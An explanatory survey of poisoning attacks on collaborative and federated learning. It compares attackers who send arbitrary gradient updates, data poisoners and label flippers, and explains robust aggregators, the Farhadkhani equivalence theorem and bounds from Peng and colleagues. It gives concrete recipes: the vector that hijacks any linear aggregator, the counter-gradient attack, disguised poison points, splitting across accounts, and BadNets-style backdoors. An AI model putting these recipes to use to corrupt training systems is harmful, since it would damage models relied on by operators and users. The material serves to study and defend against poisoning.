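# Poisoning collaborative training: attackers who can send arbitrary updates and attackers who can only contribute data

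## What each attacker can change

Collaborative training builds one machine-learning model from the contributions of many people or machines. The contributors may be hospitals that keep their patient records in-house, mobile phone owners, paid workers who label images, or members of the public whose text and pictures a web crawler collects. The system's operator can rarely vouch for all of them. A contributor can submit material designed to damage or steer the model, which researchers call poisoning.

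What a poisoner can submit depends on the system. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes outsiders who can supply only data, either by leaving corrupted files on the web for a crawler to find or by sending corrupted samples directly to a spam filter or chatbot. It also describes federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and send the results to a central server. A user in this system controls the data and labels on their device, and also the message the device sends to the server. There is a large literature on attackers who control this message, much of it under the name "Byzantine" machine learning. The word comes from distributed computing, where a Byzantine fault is a failure in which a machine may do anything.

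### One round of training

A model's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. A loss function measures how badly the model's predictions fit the data. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights a small distance the opposite way and repeats. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe how several contributors share this work. In round t:

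1. The server sends the current weights, xₜ, to all n workers.
2. Each honest worker draws a sample from its data and computes a gradient Vᵢ at those weights.
3. The server combines the n vectors with a rule F, the aggregator. The usual rule is the mean.
4. The server moves the weights: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ), where γₜ is the size of the step.

In federated learning, a device often takes several steps on its own data and sends back the change in the weights instead of a single gradient. The term "update" covers both.

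Now suppose that one worker is malicious. In the pseudocode in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an honest machine returns the gradient of its loss, while a Byzantine machine can return any vector, written as an asterisk. The server receives only a list of numbers and cannot directly check whether a worker computed them from real data.

The attacker's position is quite different if the contributor hands over a data point and the server computes the gradient, with steps 1, 3 and 4 unchanged. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) traces the difference between the two threat models to whether the system trusts workers to calculate gradients. In a gradient attack, the contributor sends an update of its own choosing, while in data poisoning it supplies crafted data and someone else, or at least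 untampered software, computes the gradient correctly.

The type of system does not always determine which kind of attacker is involved. A phone owner in a federated network may feed bad photographs to an unmodified app, and this is data poisoning even though the server receives updates. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) uses separate functions for tampering with the local dataset and manipulating the local update. Other authors say "model poisoning" where Blanchard and colleagues say "Byzantine". Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, rank model poisoning as the stronger attack for the standard reason that the updates need not correspond to any ordinary local training.

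### Three nested sets

Fix the current weights and ask which vectors an attacker could cause the aggregator to receive. For a model with d weights:

- A gradient attacker can choose any vector in ℝᵈ, the space of all lists of d numbers.
- A data poisoner can choose any gradient that a permitted data point produces at the current weights. The permitted data points form the feasible set, and the gradients they produce are the reachable gradients.
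- A label flipper can choose only among the gradients that existing examples produce once the attacker has changed their labels.

Each set lies inside the one above it, because an existing photograph with a wrong label is still a permitted data point, and the gradient of a permitted data point is still a vector. Bouaziz and colleagues defined the outer sets. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) added the innermost one to model workers who receive a fixed batch of images and pick each label from a fixed list.

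A data poisoner can reach far fewer gradients than an attacker who sends arbitrary updates. Bouaziz and colleagues worked with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so a data poisoner has 3,072 numbers to adjust, each a whole number from 0 to 255, plus a choice of ten labels. Common neural networks have far more weights than that, so the reachable gradients fill only a thin part of ℝᵈ, and there may be no picture that produces the gradient an attacker wants to send. A label flipper has even fewer options, because each existing picture can produce only ten gradients, nine of them from wrong labels.

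An attacker who can only contribute data has fewer possible updates to choose from than one who can send arbitrary updates, but some of them may still do serious damage. Theorists have proved the two attacks equivalent in convex settings, where the loss has no local minima to get stuck in, and Bouaziz and colleagues found that poisoned images can also ruin a neural network, though less effectively than arbitrary updates. A data poisoner can carry out any label-flipping attack, and an attacker who can send arbitrary updates can carry out any data-poisoning attack. A defence proved to work against arbitrary updates therefore also works against updates that come from data. These inferences hold only if the rest of the threat model stays the same, including how the server groups and weights the contributions, and in published comparisons it often differs.

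Clean-label poisoning falls outside this sequence. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it as data poisoning in which the attacker controls the examples but not their labels. This can happen in malware detection, when attackers submit files and antivirus products label them. Clean-label poisoning and label flipping are both restricted forms of data poisoning, but neither is a special case of the other.

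### Ten workers and one weight

Logistic regression gives a sense of how much being restricted to data can limit an attacker. This simple model outputs a probability p that an example belongs to class 1. For an example with feature x and label y, where y is 0 or 1, the gradient with respect to the feature's weight is (p − y)x. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi derive the same expression for any number of classes.

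Suppose ten workers take part, and nine honest ones each send the gradient 0.5. The tenth is an attacker who can send any update and sends −9.5. The total is 4.5 − 9.5 = −5, so the mean is −0.5. The server takes a step of the same size as it would if all ten were honest, but in the opposite direction.

Suppose the tenth worker can only supply an example whose feature has size at most 1. The probability p lies strictly between 0 and 1, so p − y lies strictly between −1 and 1, and the gradient (p − y)x stays above −1. The total therefore stays above 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, and the mean stays above 0.35. The attacker can shorten the step by less than a third and cannot reverse it.

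More data-only attackers could reverse the step. If they make up a fraction α of all workers, the mean stays above 0.5(1 − α) − α = 0.5 − 1.5α. This bound is zero when α is one third, so the attackers must make up more than one third of all workers to reverse the step. Against nine honest workers, four attackers are too few (4 of 13, or 31%), but five might be enough (5 of 14, or 36%).

The gradients an attacker can produce from permitted data depend on the model's current weights. To get a gradient close to −1, the attacker needs an example with a feature of 1 and a label of 1 to which the model gives a probability near zero. An untrained model with all its weights at zero gives every example a probability of one half, so the lowest gradient that permitted data can produce is −0.5. One poisoner then lowers the mean only to 0.4, and more than half of the workers would have to be poisoners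 to reverse the step.

An attacker who can only flip labels does even worse. Suppose the tenth worker holds an existing example with a feature of 0.4 and the weights are at zero. The only possible gradients are 0.2, if the label is 0, and −0.2, if the label is 1. The mean gradient is then 0.47 or 0.43.

All of this protection comes from the bound on the feature. If the system accepted a feature of 19, an example with the label 1 would have the gradient (0.5 − 1) × 19 = −9.5 at zero weights, and the data poisoner would have the same effect as the gradient attacker. The safety of a data-only system therefore depends heavily on what its feasible set excludes. Pixel values have a natural range, but other kinds of input may be unbounded unless someone sets a limit.

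### Why one arbitrary update defeats any average

The figure −9.5 comes from a general recipe. Blanchard and colleagues proved in 2017 that a single contributor who can send any vector controls the output of every linear aggregator, which is to say every rule of the form

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

in which none of the weights λᵢ is zero. Let U be the vector that the attacker wants the server to adopt, and let the attacker be worker n. The attacker sends

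Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

Multiplying the attacker's vector by λₙ gives U minus the weighted sum of the other vectors. The server then adds that weighted sum, so the two sums cancel, leaving F = U. For the mean, every λᵢ is 1/n, so the attacker sends nU minus the sum of the other vectors. If n = 10, U = −0.5 and the other nine vectors sum to 4.5, the attacker sends −5 − 4.5 = −9.5.

Adding honest workers does not help, because the attacker can send a longer vector. Weighting contributors by the amount of data they hold does not help either. The server could defeat the attack by setting the attacker's weight, λₙ, to zero, but Blanchard and colleagues point out that it would first have to know which worker to exclude.

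The proof assumes that the attacker can send any vector and knows what the others have sent. Without that knowledge, the attacker loses precision but can still wreck the training. In the ten-worker example, a blind guess of −1000 drags the mean to −99.55. If the attacker cannot send arbitrary vectors, the proof fails at its first step, because the required Vₙ may not be a reachable gradient.

### Robust aggregators

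Since no weighted average is safe, the defences are non-linear. The most obvious one picks the submitted vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding attackers can beat it. One submits a distant vector, which shifts the centre of the group towards it, and the other submits a vector at the shifted centre, which the rule then selects. Three more robust rules recur throughout the literature.

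The coordinate-wise median takes each of the d entries separately and returns the middle value among the workers.

The trimmed mean also works entry by entry. It discards a fixed fraction of the largest values and the same fraction of the smallest, then averages the rest.

Multi-Krum compares whole vectors. It scores each one by its average squared distance to its nearest neighbours, then averages the vectors with the lowest scores. The number of neighbours depends on how many attackers the designer expects, and the exact formula varies slightly between papers. Krum, the original version, keeps only the vector with the lowest score.

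When set to allow for one attacker, all three return 0.5 in the ten-worker example, whatever the tenth worker sends. But the example is an easy case because its honest workers agree perfectly. Real contributors hold different data and send different gradients, and this heterogeneity makes malicious updates harder to detect. Shome and Eiers describe the ALIE attack, which estimates the spread of the honest values in each coordinate and shifts the malicious values in a harmful direction while keeping them within the plausible range, so no single malicious update has to look like an outlier.

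*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) measures an aggregator by its worst-case error, defined as the squared distance between its output and the honest mean, divided by the variance of the honest vectors. With f attackers among n workers, no aggregator can guarantee a ratio below f/(n − 2f). This floor is 1/8 for one attacker in ten and 2 for four in ten. When half the workers are attackers, no guarantee is possible because the server cannot identify which half is honest. Bareilles and colleagues also gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust in this sense, nine years after its introduction and long after practitioners had come to prefer it to Krum.

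### Read access, timing and numbers

Attackers differ in write access, meaning whether they can change updates, whole data points, or only labels. Studies that differ in write access usually differ in other ways too, which makes their results easy to misread. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) lists the route of attack separately from whether attackers can inspect the model, collude, or adapt during training, and from how often they take part.

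Read access is what an attacker can see. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) distinguishes three degrees of it: no view of the model, a view of one version that may be out of date, and a view of the current round's weights. NIST uses a similar scale, from white-box (full knowledge) through grey-box to black-box (almost none). Read access greatly helps an attacker who can also change something, as the proof for linear aggregators showed, but it does not by itself let an attacker change anything.

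"Gradient access" can mean permission to read other contributors' gradients or permission to send one's own. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker, for instance, can read every gradient but cannot send any. From here on, "gradient access" means permission to send gradients.

Timing also confuses comparisons between the two attackers. Bouaziz and colleagues observe that researchers usually let gradient attackers compute a fresh attack at every step, while data poisoners usually have to craft their poison once, before training begins. Comparing published results therefore mixes the effect of write access with the effect of repetition. These effects can be hard to tell apart by eye because even a one-time poison keeps producing new gradients as the weights change, though the attacker no longer controls them. In the logistic example, a planted point with feature 1 and label 1 contributes −0.5 to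 the gradient while the model gives it a probability of 0.5, but only −0.1 once the model has learned to give it 0.9. An attacker who can submit again would replace the point at that stage. Bouaziz and colleagues put both attackers on the same footing by letting both recompute.

The contamination level is the share of contributions under the attacker's control, and its meaning depends on what one counts. One per cent of user accounts need not be one per cent of data points. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi use two numbers, the fraction k of the examples that pass through the attacker's hands and the fraction b of those whose labels the attacker may change. The product kb is the share of corrupted labels in the whole batch. An attacker who handles a fifth of the examples and may flip a quarter of them corrupts 5% of the labels, and so does one who handles 5% and flips them all, though the first has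 many more examples to choose from. (They call k the "write-access fraction", but it is a quantity. It does not describe what kind of thing the attacker can change.)

Four of the works above show how these choices combine. In each of them the attackers act afresh in every round.

| Work | Attackers can change | Attackers can read | Share of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and colleagues | Updates | The aggregator and every other worker's vector | One for the result on averages; fewer than half for Krum |
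| Bouaziz and colleagues | Updates or images, for comparison | The weights, the aggregator and a separate sample of similar data, but not the honest batch | A set fraction of each batch |
| El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi | Labels | The weights and all gradients | A fraction k of examples, with a limit b on flips |
| Shome and Eiers | Updates | Possibly the current model | Fewer than half; 9 of 25 in the main tests |

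### Kinds of harm

Attackers also have different aims. An availability attack aims to make the model useless. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, complete success means an accuracy of about 10%, the same as random guessing. In an early case, attackers could send spam full of words that are common in legitimate email, so that a filter trained on those messages would begin to block legitimate email too. Bouaziz and colleagues also consider a milder aim, slowing training down, which matters when training is expensive. The attacker tries to make the average gradient perpendicular to the honest one, so that each step takes as much computation as before but makes almost no progress.

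A targeted attack tries to make the model fail on chosen inputs while working normally on others. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of Venomave, which makes a speech recognition system misidentify a specific digit when a specific person says it.

A backdoor is a targeted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In the 2017 attack BadNets, the attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels to a class the attacker chooses. The trained model then assigns that class to any image that bears the patch. NIST notes that such an attacker needs some control over the training data and, later, over the input that carries the trigger. The attacker can wait until after training to choose which input to target.

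Attacks with different aims call for different measurements. Availability attacks usually show up in ordinary performance figures, as NIST notes, because accuracy collapses. A backdoored model can keep its accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a tester who never presents the trigger may notice nothing. How much write access an attacker needs also depends on the aim. According to NIST, simple label flipping may require a large percentage of poisoned samples to destroy a model's availability, whereas an attacker who controls labels can cause one specific error by inserting several examples with the wrong label.

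## Theory: when crafted data can do everything an arbitrary update can

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for one family of systems, an attacker who can steer the shared model to a target by sending arbitrary updates can also steer it as close as they like to that target by contributing data. Accepting only data therefore does not make these systems much safer than accepting updates, although the attacker in the ten-worker example, who had one bounded data point, could shorten the server's step but not reverse it.

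Farhadkhani and colleagues proved the theorem in response to some researchers who had dismissed gradient attacks as unrealistic. In their slides for the paper, they wrote "Very harmful. But is it realistic?" beside gradient attacks and "Very realistic. But is it harmful?" beside data poisoning. If the two attacks can do the same damage, results about one carry over to the other.

### A local model for every user

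The theorem concerns personalised learning, in which each user gets a model of their own. Recommendation and autocompletion systems often work this way. User i has a dataset Dᵢ and a local model θᵢ, which is a list of d weights. The system also keeps a global model ρ with the same number of weights. Training looks for the values of ρ and all the θᵢ that minimise

Loss = Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ, Dᵢ) + Σ R(ρ, θᵢ),

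where both sums run over the users. Lᵢ measures how badly a local model fits its user's data. R is a penalty that grows as the local model moves away from the global one. A user with few data points ends up with a local model close to the global one, since little holds it anywhere else. A user with many points can afford to differ.

The theorem covers three penalties: the squared distance λ‖ρ − θᵢ‖², the plain distance λ‖ρ − θᵢ‖, and a smoothed distance without the kink at zero. The weight λ sets how tightly the penalty ties each local model θᵢ to the global model ρ. As λ goes to infinity, the local models converge to the global one, which gives ordinary federated learning.

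In the federated version, the server sends out ρ, and each user adjusts their local model and sends back the gradient of their own penalty with respect to ρ. The server sums these gradients and takes a step. For the squared penalty, user i's message is 2λ(ρ − θᵢ), so it depends on the user's data only through the local model. Anyone who can place their local model anywhere in ℝᵈ can therefore send any vector in ℝᵈ while following the protocol. This is the main difference from the systems described so far, where a gradient came directly from a data point and few gradients were reachable.

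The server ignores any message that no local model could have produced. Under the squared penalty, a local model could produce any message, so the server ignores none. Under the plain distance, an honest message is never longer than λ, so the server can ignore anything longer. This gives the gradient attacker less freedom than the one Blanchard and colleagues considered.

The theorem also applies when a single machine collects everyone's data and minimises the same loss. In that case, a user can attack only by poisoning their data.

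### Local PAC* learning

The theorem also requires the system to be locally PAC* learning, which means that honest users who supply enough data will probably get models close to the ones they prefer. Each honest user i has a preferred model, θᵢ†, and labels data in line with it, perhaps with some noise. For any tolerance ε, any failure probability δ, any group of honest users and any data from everybody else, there must be a number m such that, if each user in the group supplies at least m points, all their local models are within ε of their preferred models with probability at least 1 − δ. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard notion in learning theory, and the asterisk marks that Farhadkhani and colleagues leave out its usual conditions on complexity.

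They argue that any personalised system should have this property, because users who contribute a lot of data and still get a model that ignores their views have little reason to stay. They also prove that linear and logistic regression have it under all three penalties. With m points from an honest user, the pull of the data towards the preferred model grows in proportion to m. The error from noisy labels grows more slowly, at most like m^0.75, and the pull of the penalty stays bounded. The distance between the local model and the preferred one is therefore at most

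(b·m^0.75 + c) / (a·m)

for some constants a, b and c, and this shrinks to zero as m grows.

The guarantee of local PAC* learning does not cover the global model, and the number m may depend on what other users submit. The system also cannot restrict the guarantee to honest users. Someone who labels data according to a model they do not believe in will get that model as their local model, just as an honest user would.

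### The proof

The theorem assumes local PAC* learning, convex losses, one of the three penalties and a constant step size. Under these assumptions, for any data from the other users and any target for the global model, an attacker can drive the global model to the target with a convergent sequence of updates if and only if, for every ε > 0, the attacker can craft a dataset that brings the global model within ε of the target. The proof uses an intermediate attack, in which the attacker fixes a false local model and otherwise behaves normally.

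**From a gradient attack to a false model.** Suppose the attacker's messages settle at a vector g and the global model settles at ρ*. The model has stopped moving, so the honest users' gradients must add up to −g. The attacker now looks for a local model that would produce the message g by honest calculation. Under the squared penalty the answer is

θ_false = ρ* − g/(2λ).

If the attacker freezes their local model there, the honest message at ρ* is g, and ρ* is still a resting point. The convexity assumptions make it the only one, so training ends in the same place. Under the distance penalties, the attacker may only be able to match g approximately, but convexity means the resulting error in the global model can be made as small as desired.

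**From a false model to a dataset.** The attacker draws random inputs and labels them with θ_false. By local PAC* learning, a large enough dataset puts the attacker's local model as close to θ_false as they like. A small error in this local model causes only a small error in the global one. To see why, consider a small region around the outcome the attacker wants. The total loss everywhere outside it exceeds the minimum by at least some amount η. A small enough shift in the attacker's local model raises the loss at the desired outcome by at most η/3 and lowers it outside the region by at most η/3. The loss at every outside point is still at least η/3 higher than at the desired outcome, so the new minimum lies inside the region.

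**From a dataset back to updates.** Training on any poisoned dataset gives the attacker a local model. The attacker can freeze that model and send the corresponding gradient in each round. If the step size is small enough, the global model converges to where the poisoned data would have taken it. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) concludes from the equivalence that securing training against poisoned data is as hard as securing gradient aggregation, at least in this setting.

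The theorem puts no limit on the size of the dataset, so a data poisoner may need a very large one to do as much harm as a gradient attacker. But an audit of the updates could expose a gradient attacker, whereas a poisoner can hand over the whole dataset and prove that every calculation was correct. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that in content moderation, where people sincerely disagree about which words are abusive, a poisoner can always claim to hold the views expressed in the data. An operator who discards such data as outliers risks discarding the views of real minorities too.

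### One data point against ten honest users

For linear regression, the second step can require only one data point. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that, under the squared penalty, this point can move the global model exactly to any target.

A local model θ predicts θx for a feature x, and the loss on a point with label y is ½(θx − y)². The penalty for differing from the global model ρ is ½(ρ − θ)², and there is no other regularisation. Ten honest users each have so much data that their local models stay at 0. The attacker, user s, wants the global model to be 1.

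At the minimum, the derivative of the total loss with respect to ρ must be zero:

10(ρ − 0) + (ρ − θₛ) = 0.

Setting ρ = 1 gives θₛ = 11. With this penalty, the global model is the mean of the eleven local models, which is 11/11 = 1.

The derivative with respect to the attacker's own local model must be zero as well:

(θₛx − y)x + (θₛ − ρ) = 0.

With θₛ = 11 and ρ = 1, this becomes (11x − y)x = −10. The point with feature −10 and label −111 satisfies it. The false model predicts 11 × (−10) = −110, which is 1 more than the label, and 1 × (−10) = −10. Both conditions hold, and since the loss is strictly convex in ρ and θₛ, no other pair of values does better. (The formula printed in the paper's appendix has a sign slip. It would give a feature of 10 and a label of 109, for which the local derivative is 20. Reversing the sign of the feature repairs it, and the result stands.)

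Against 100 honest users, the attacker's local model must be 101, and the recipe gives a feature of −100 and a label of −10,101. That model predicts −10,100, so the difference is again 1, and 1 × (−100) cancels the penalty's pull of 101 − 1 = 100. But this point is now easy to spot if honest features lie between −1 and 1 and honest labels are near 0. In general, the feature grows in proportion to the number of users and the label in proportion to the square of that number, so Farhadkhani and colleagues concede that basic outlier detection could flag the point.

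They fix this by replacing the point with many smaller ones, whose number also grows with the square of the number of users. Dividing the feature and the label by 100 gives a feature of −1 and a label of −101.01. Each of these points contributes (−101 + 101.01) × (−1) = −0.01 to the derivative, so 10,000 copies add up to the required −100.

The feature is now ordinary, but the label is still unusual. By the same equation, the attacker can disguise the label too, or trade size against number in other ways. In each row below, the attacker sets the global model to 1 against 100 honest users.

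| Feature | Label | Contribution per point | Points needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −10,101 | −100 | 1 |
| 1 | 201 | −100 | 1 |
| −1 | −101.01 | −0.01 | 10,000 |
| 1/202 | 1 | −1/404 | 40,400 |

In the last row, no single point looks odd, because a label of 1 on a tiny feature could pass for noise around the honest model. The poison works because the loss adds up 40,400 such points, all erring in the same direction. The data poisoner in the earlier logistic example achieved so little because they supplied only one point and had one tenth of the influence.

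The ten or hundred honest users in these examples keep their local models at 0 throughout. Local PAC* learning protects people who contribute a lot of data. The attack harms the global model, and therefore also newcomers and occasional users, who have too little data to keep their local models from following it.

### What no algorithm can guarantee

The equivalence let Farhadkhani and colleagues extend two impossibility results from gradient attacks to data poisoning. Both apply to every learning algorithm, including those designed to be robust. Suppose that f of n users are attackers and that the honest users supply unlimited data. The natural goal is the mean of the honest users' preferred models. The honest users' heterogeneity is the largest distance between any two of these models. An algorithm is robust with constant C if the distance between its global model and the mean is always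 at most C times the heterogeneity, plus an arbitrarily small error.

As with robust aggregators, no constant works when attackers make up half of the users or more. Suppose 50 of 100 users submit data from the model −1 and the other 50 submit data from the model 1. Whichever half is honest, its users agree perfectly, so the algorithm must return −1 if the first 50 are honest and 1 if the other 50 are. The data are the same in both cases, so the algorithm cannot return the right answer in both.

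With fewer attackers, C must be at least f/(n − f). For n = 100 and f = 10, this is 10/90, or about 0.11. Suppose 90 users submit data from the model 0 and ten submit data from the model 1. If the ten are the attackers, the honest users all agree on 0, so the algorithm must return 0. If the ten are honest and ten of the other users are attackers, the honest users are 80 at 0 and ten at 1, with a mean of 1/9. The algorithm sees the same data in both cases, so it still returns 0 and misses the honest mean by 1/9 of the distance between the two models. By the same argument, the error is one third with 25 attackers and two thirds with 40.

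The same hundred users also attain the lower bound that Bareilles and colleagues give for aggregators, f/(n − 2f), which measures error differently, as the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the honest models. Here the squared error is 1/81 and the variance is 8/81, so the ratio is 1/8, which equals 10/(100 − 20).

These attackers answer questions just as an honest user with a different opinion would, so no filter on the data can remove the bound. The bound shrinks to zero only as the honest users come to agree, and they often disagree in applications such as content recommendation.

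### The counter-gradient attack

The theorem shows that a poisoned dataset exists, but an attacker still has to find it. Farhadkhani and colleagues start from a gradient attack that is simple to run. The recipe against averages in Blanchard and colleagues' proof needs the other workers' current vectors. The counter-gradient attack uses the vectors from the previous round instead, and the attacker can work out their sum from the way the global model moved:

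1. Take the change in the global model over the last round, divide it by the step size, and subtract the attacker's own last message. With the right signs, this gives the sum of the honest gradients in that round.
2. Assume that the honest users will send the same sum again.
3. Send the permitted message that would then bring the global model closest to the target.

The attacker needs to know only the step sizes, the last two global models and the target. Under the squared penalty, which permits every message, the only error comes from the change in the honest gradients between rounds. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that these changes shrink to zero if the losses are convex and smooth and the step size is small enough, so the global model converges exactly to the target.

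With the ten honest users above, a step size of 0.01 and a global model that starts at 0, the attacker first sends −100 and the model jumps to 1. The attacker assumed that the honest gradients would stay at zero, but they push the model back toward 0, so the next values are 0.9, 1.01 and 0.989, and the swings keep shrinking. The attacker's messages settle at −10. Putting g = −10 into the formula for the false model gives 1 + 10 = 11, the value that training on the single data point had to produce.

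### The MNIST test

The same chain of attacks works on a real dataset, with some important qualifications. Farhadkhani and colleagues used a linear classifier and MNIST, a standard set of small pictures of handwritten digits. Ten honest users each had 6,000 pictures. The attacker's target was a model that reads every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on, with 9 read as 0. Such a model gets every digit wrong, which is far worse than guessing. Under the squared penalty, the counter-gradient attack drove the global model all the way to this target.

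Farhadkhani and colleagues then turned the attack into data. They generated random pictures, shifted each one to a point where the false model gives all ten digits equal probability, added a little noise, and labelled the result with the model's probabilities. Labelling random pictures without shifting them would work in principle, but it is inefficient. A classifier is nearly certain about most pictures, and a confident label shows only which side of a boundary the picture is on, whereas labels near the boundary show much more precisely where it runs. When 2,000 of the shifted pictures were added to 60,000 honest ones, an addition of 3.3%, the poisoned model relabelled the digits as the attacker wanted.

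That figure understates what a real attacker would have to do. Each poisoned picture carried ten probabilities instead of one label, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker would in practice have to submit the same picture many times with different labels. The pictures could also contain pixel values outside the permitted range, which makes them easy to detect. When the researchers rescaled and clipped the pictures to fit the range, the attack needed about 100,000 of them, more than the honest dataset in the main test. They demonstrated this version against two honest users instead of ten.

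Farhadkhani and colleagues also started training near the point where they expected it to finish, because convergence was slow. The result is good evidence that the poisoned model minimises the loss, which is what the theorem is about, but weaker evidence that an ordinary training run of ordinary length would reach that model.

### A penalty that limits both attackers

When Farhadkhani and colleagues replaced the squared distance between the local and global models with the plain distance, the counter-gradient attack on MNIST failed. Under the squared distance, a local model pulls harder the further it is from the global one, so an attacker can gain influence by moving its local model further away. Under the plain distance, each user pulls with a force of at most λ. With ten honest users at 0 and one attacker, the global model stays at 0 wherever the attacker's local model goes, because the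 honest users' combined pull can outweigh the attacker's.

The equivalence theorem also holds for this penalty, so the two attackers can do equal harm, though both can do much less here.

Even so, the defence depends on how much honest users agree. With one weight, the plain distance makes the global model the median of the local models. If five honest users have local models at −1 and five at 1, a single attacker can put the median anywhere between −1 and 1 by choosing that value as its local model. With many weights, the global model is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the local models. Farhadkhani and colleagues cite earlier work showing that users can still gain slightly by misreporting their preferences under the geometric median.

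*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024), a follow-up that shares two authors with the 2022 paper, describes the earlier comparison as applying only to conventional methods with no robustness of their own. This is too narrow, because the theorem also covers the plain distance, which is itself a defence, and the impossibility results cover every algorithm. The description does fit the squared penalty, and the theorem's server adds up the updates instead of using a rule such as Multi-Krum.

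### Where the assumptions matter

Deep neural networks fall outside the theorem for two reasons. Their losses are not convex, so they can have many stationary points, but the first step of the proof requires a single one. They also lack a well-defined preferred model. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. No amount of user data can single out one of these lists, yet a penalty that compares weights treats them as different models.

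The last layer is an exception. If the operator freezes all the earlier layers, those layers turn each picture into a fixed vector, and the last layer is a linear classifier of these vectors. Farhadkhani and colleagues ran the counter-gradient attack successfully on the last layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. In the data version of the attack, they submitted vectors instead of pictures, which they acknowledge is not quite data poisoning. A real poisoner would have to find a picture that the frozen layers turn into the required vector, which may be hard or impossible. Bouaziz and colleagues later compared the two kinds of attack experimentally on whole networks.

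The theorem also requires the gradient attack to converge, since it only guarantees that crafted data can bring training to the same endpoint. It does not cover an attacker who keeps changing their updates so that training never settles, or one who only wants to slow training down. An attacker can still use data to make the model useless by choosing a useless target, as in the MNIST test. The theorem doesn't address how long either attack takes. In the one-weight example, the gradient attacker reached the target in a single round.

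The theorem also relies on summing the loss over a user's points, as Farhadkhani and colleagues do, so that more data holds a user's local model in place more firmly. If the system averaged the loss instead, a large dataset would count for no more than a small one. Extra points would then no longer help the attacker who faces 100 honest users and may submit only features and labels between −1 and 1. That attacker needs a contribution of −100 at the false model, but no allowed point contributes less than −1/404, so the average cannot either. The extreme point with a label of −10,101 would still work if the honest models did not move, since averaging over a single point leaves its contribution unchanged.

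Averaging can lower accuracy even when everyone is honest. Farhadkhani and colleagues gave ten users ten pictures each from FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images, and gave one user the full set of 60,000, with 60% of the training labels randomised. The global linear model reached 80% accuracy with sums and 55% with averages. A small neural network reached 79% with sums and 58% with averages. The gap was much smaller without the random labels. Switching to averages to limit poisoners may therefore also reduce the influence of the most useful contributors.

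Allowing unusual inputs mainly saves the attacker effort. The proof for logistic regression already assumes bounded inputs, so a poisoner who stays within the permitted range can still teach any false model with enough points. The theorem stops applying only if a system limits both the range and the number of points. The system also has to limit how many accounts one person can open, because several accounts can share the work. Against 100 honest users, a single account needed 40,400 points with features and labels no larger than 1. With ten accounts, each needs a local model of only 11, because ten models at 11 and a hundred at 0 have a mean of 1. A feature of 1/22 with a label of 1 contributes −1/44 to the gradient at that model, so each account needs 440 points to supply its −10, and the total falls to 4,400.

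## Theory: when limiting the attacker to data reduces the harm

In the equivalence theorem, an attacker could match any permitted update by supplying enough of the right data. But in ordinary distributed training, each worker averages over its own examples and sends one gradient per round. Extra data does not make that gradient longer, and wrong labels can change it only by a limited amount. So although a single arbitrary update can wreck a plain mean of the workers' gradients, wrong labels do less harm. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that when honest workers hold very different data, the mean handles wrong labels as well as any rule can, up to a constant factor.

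### How far wrong labels can push a gradient

Peng and colleagues use two distances to describe a system, both measured from the average gradient of the honest workers. The heterogeneity ξ is the greatest distance to any honest worker's gradient, and the disturbance A is the greatest distance to any poisoned worker's gradient. Their central assumption is that A is finite at all weights, which fails for an attacker who can send any vector.

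They proved the assumption for softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to K classes, each with its own block of weights. As in the logistic example, the gradient in each block is the example's features multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1, whatever the label. If no feature is negative, as with pixel values, a worker's average gradient in each block is therefore no longer than its average feature vector ā. With K blocks, the whole gradient has length at most √K‖ā‖. Two such gradients can differ by at most twice that, so

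A ≤ 2√K · max‖ā‖,

where the maximum runs over all workers. The bound holds even if the attacker changes every label. The derivation would also cover an attacker who supplies new pictures, provided that the system limits pixel values and the maximum includes the pictures it would accept.

Heterogeneity, ξ, has the same upper bound. If each class belongs to a single honest worker, ξ is at least (1 − 1/R)(1 − 1/K) times the largest ‖ā‖ among the R honest workers. With nine honest workers and ten classes, ξ is at least 0.8 times the largest ‖ā‖, and A is at most 6.3 times the largest ‖ā‖. If all workers' pictures are about equally bright, A is therefore at most about eight times ξ.

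### The mean and the robust rules

Let δ be the fraction of workers who are poisoned, and let A be an upper bound on the distance between the average poisoned gradient and the average honest gradient. The mean of all the gradients differs from the honest mean by δ times that distance, so by at most δA. Peng and colleagues measure error as the squared length of the gradient of the honest workers' training loss, averaged over the rounds. This gradient is zero at a minimum of the loss. They showed that the error left after long training is of order δ²A².

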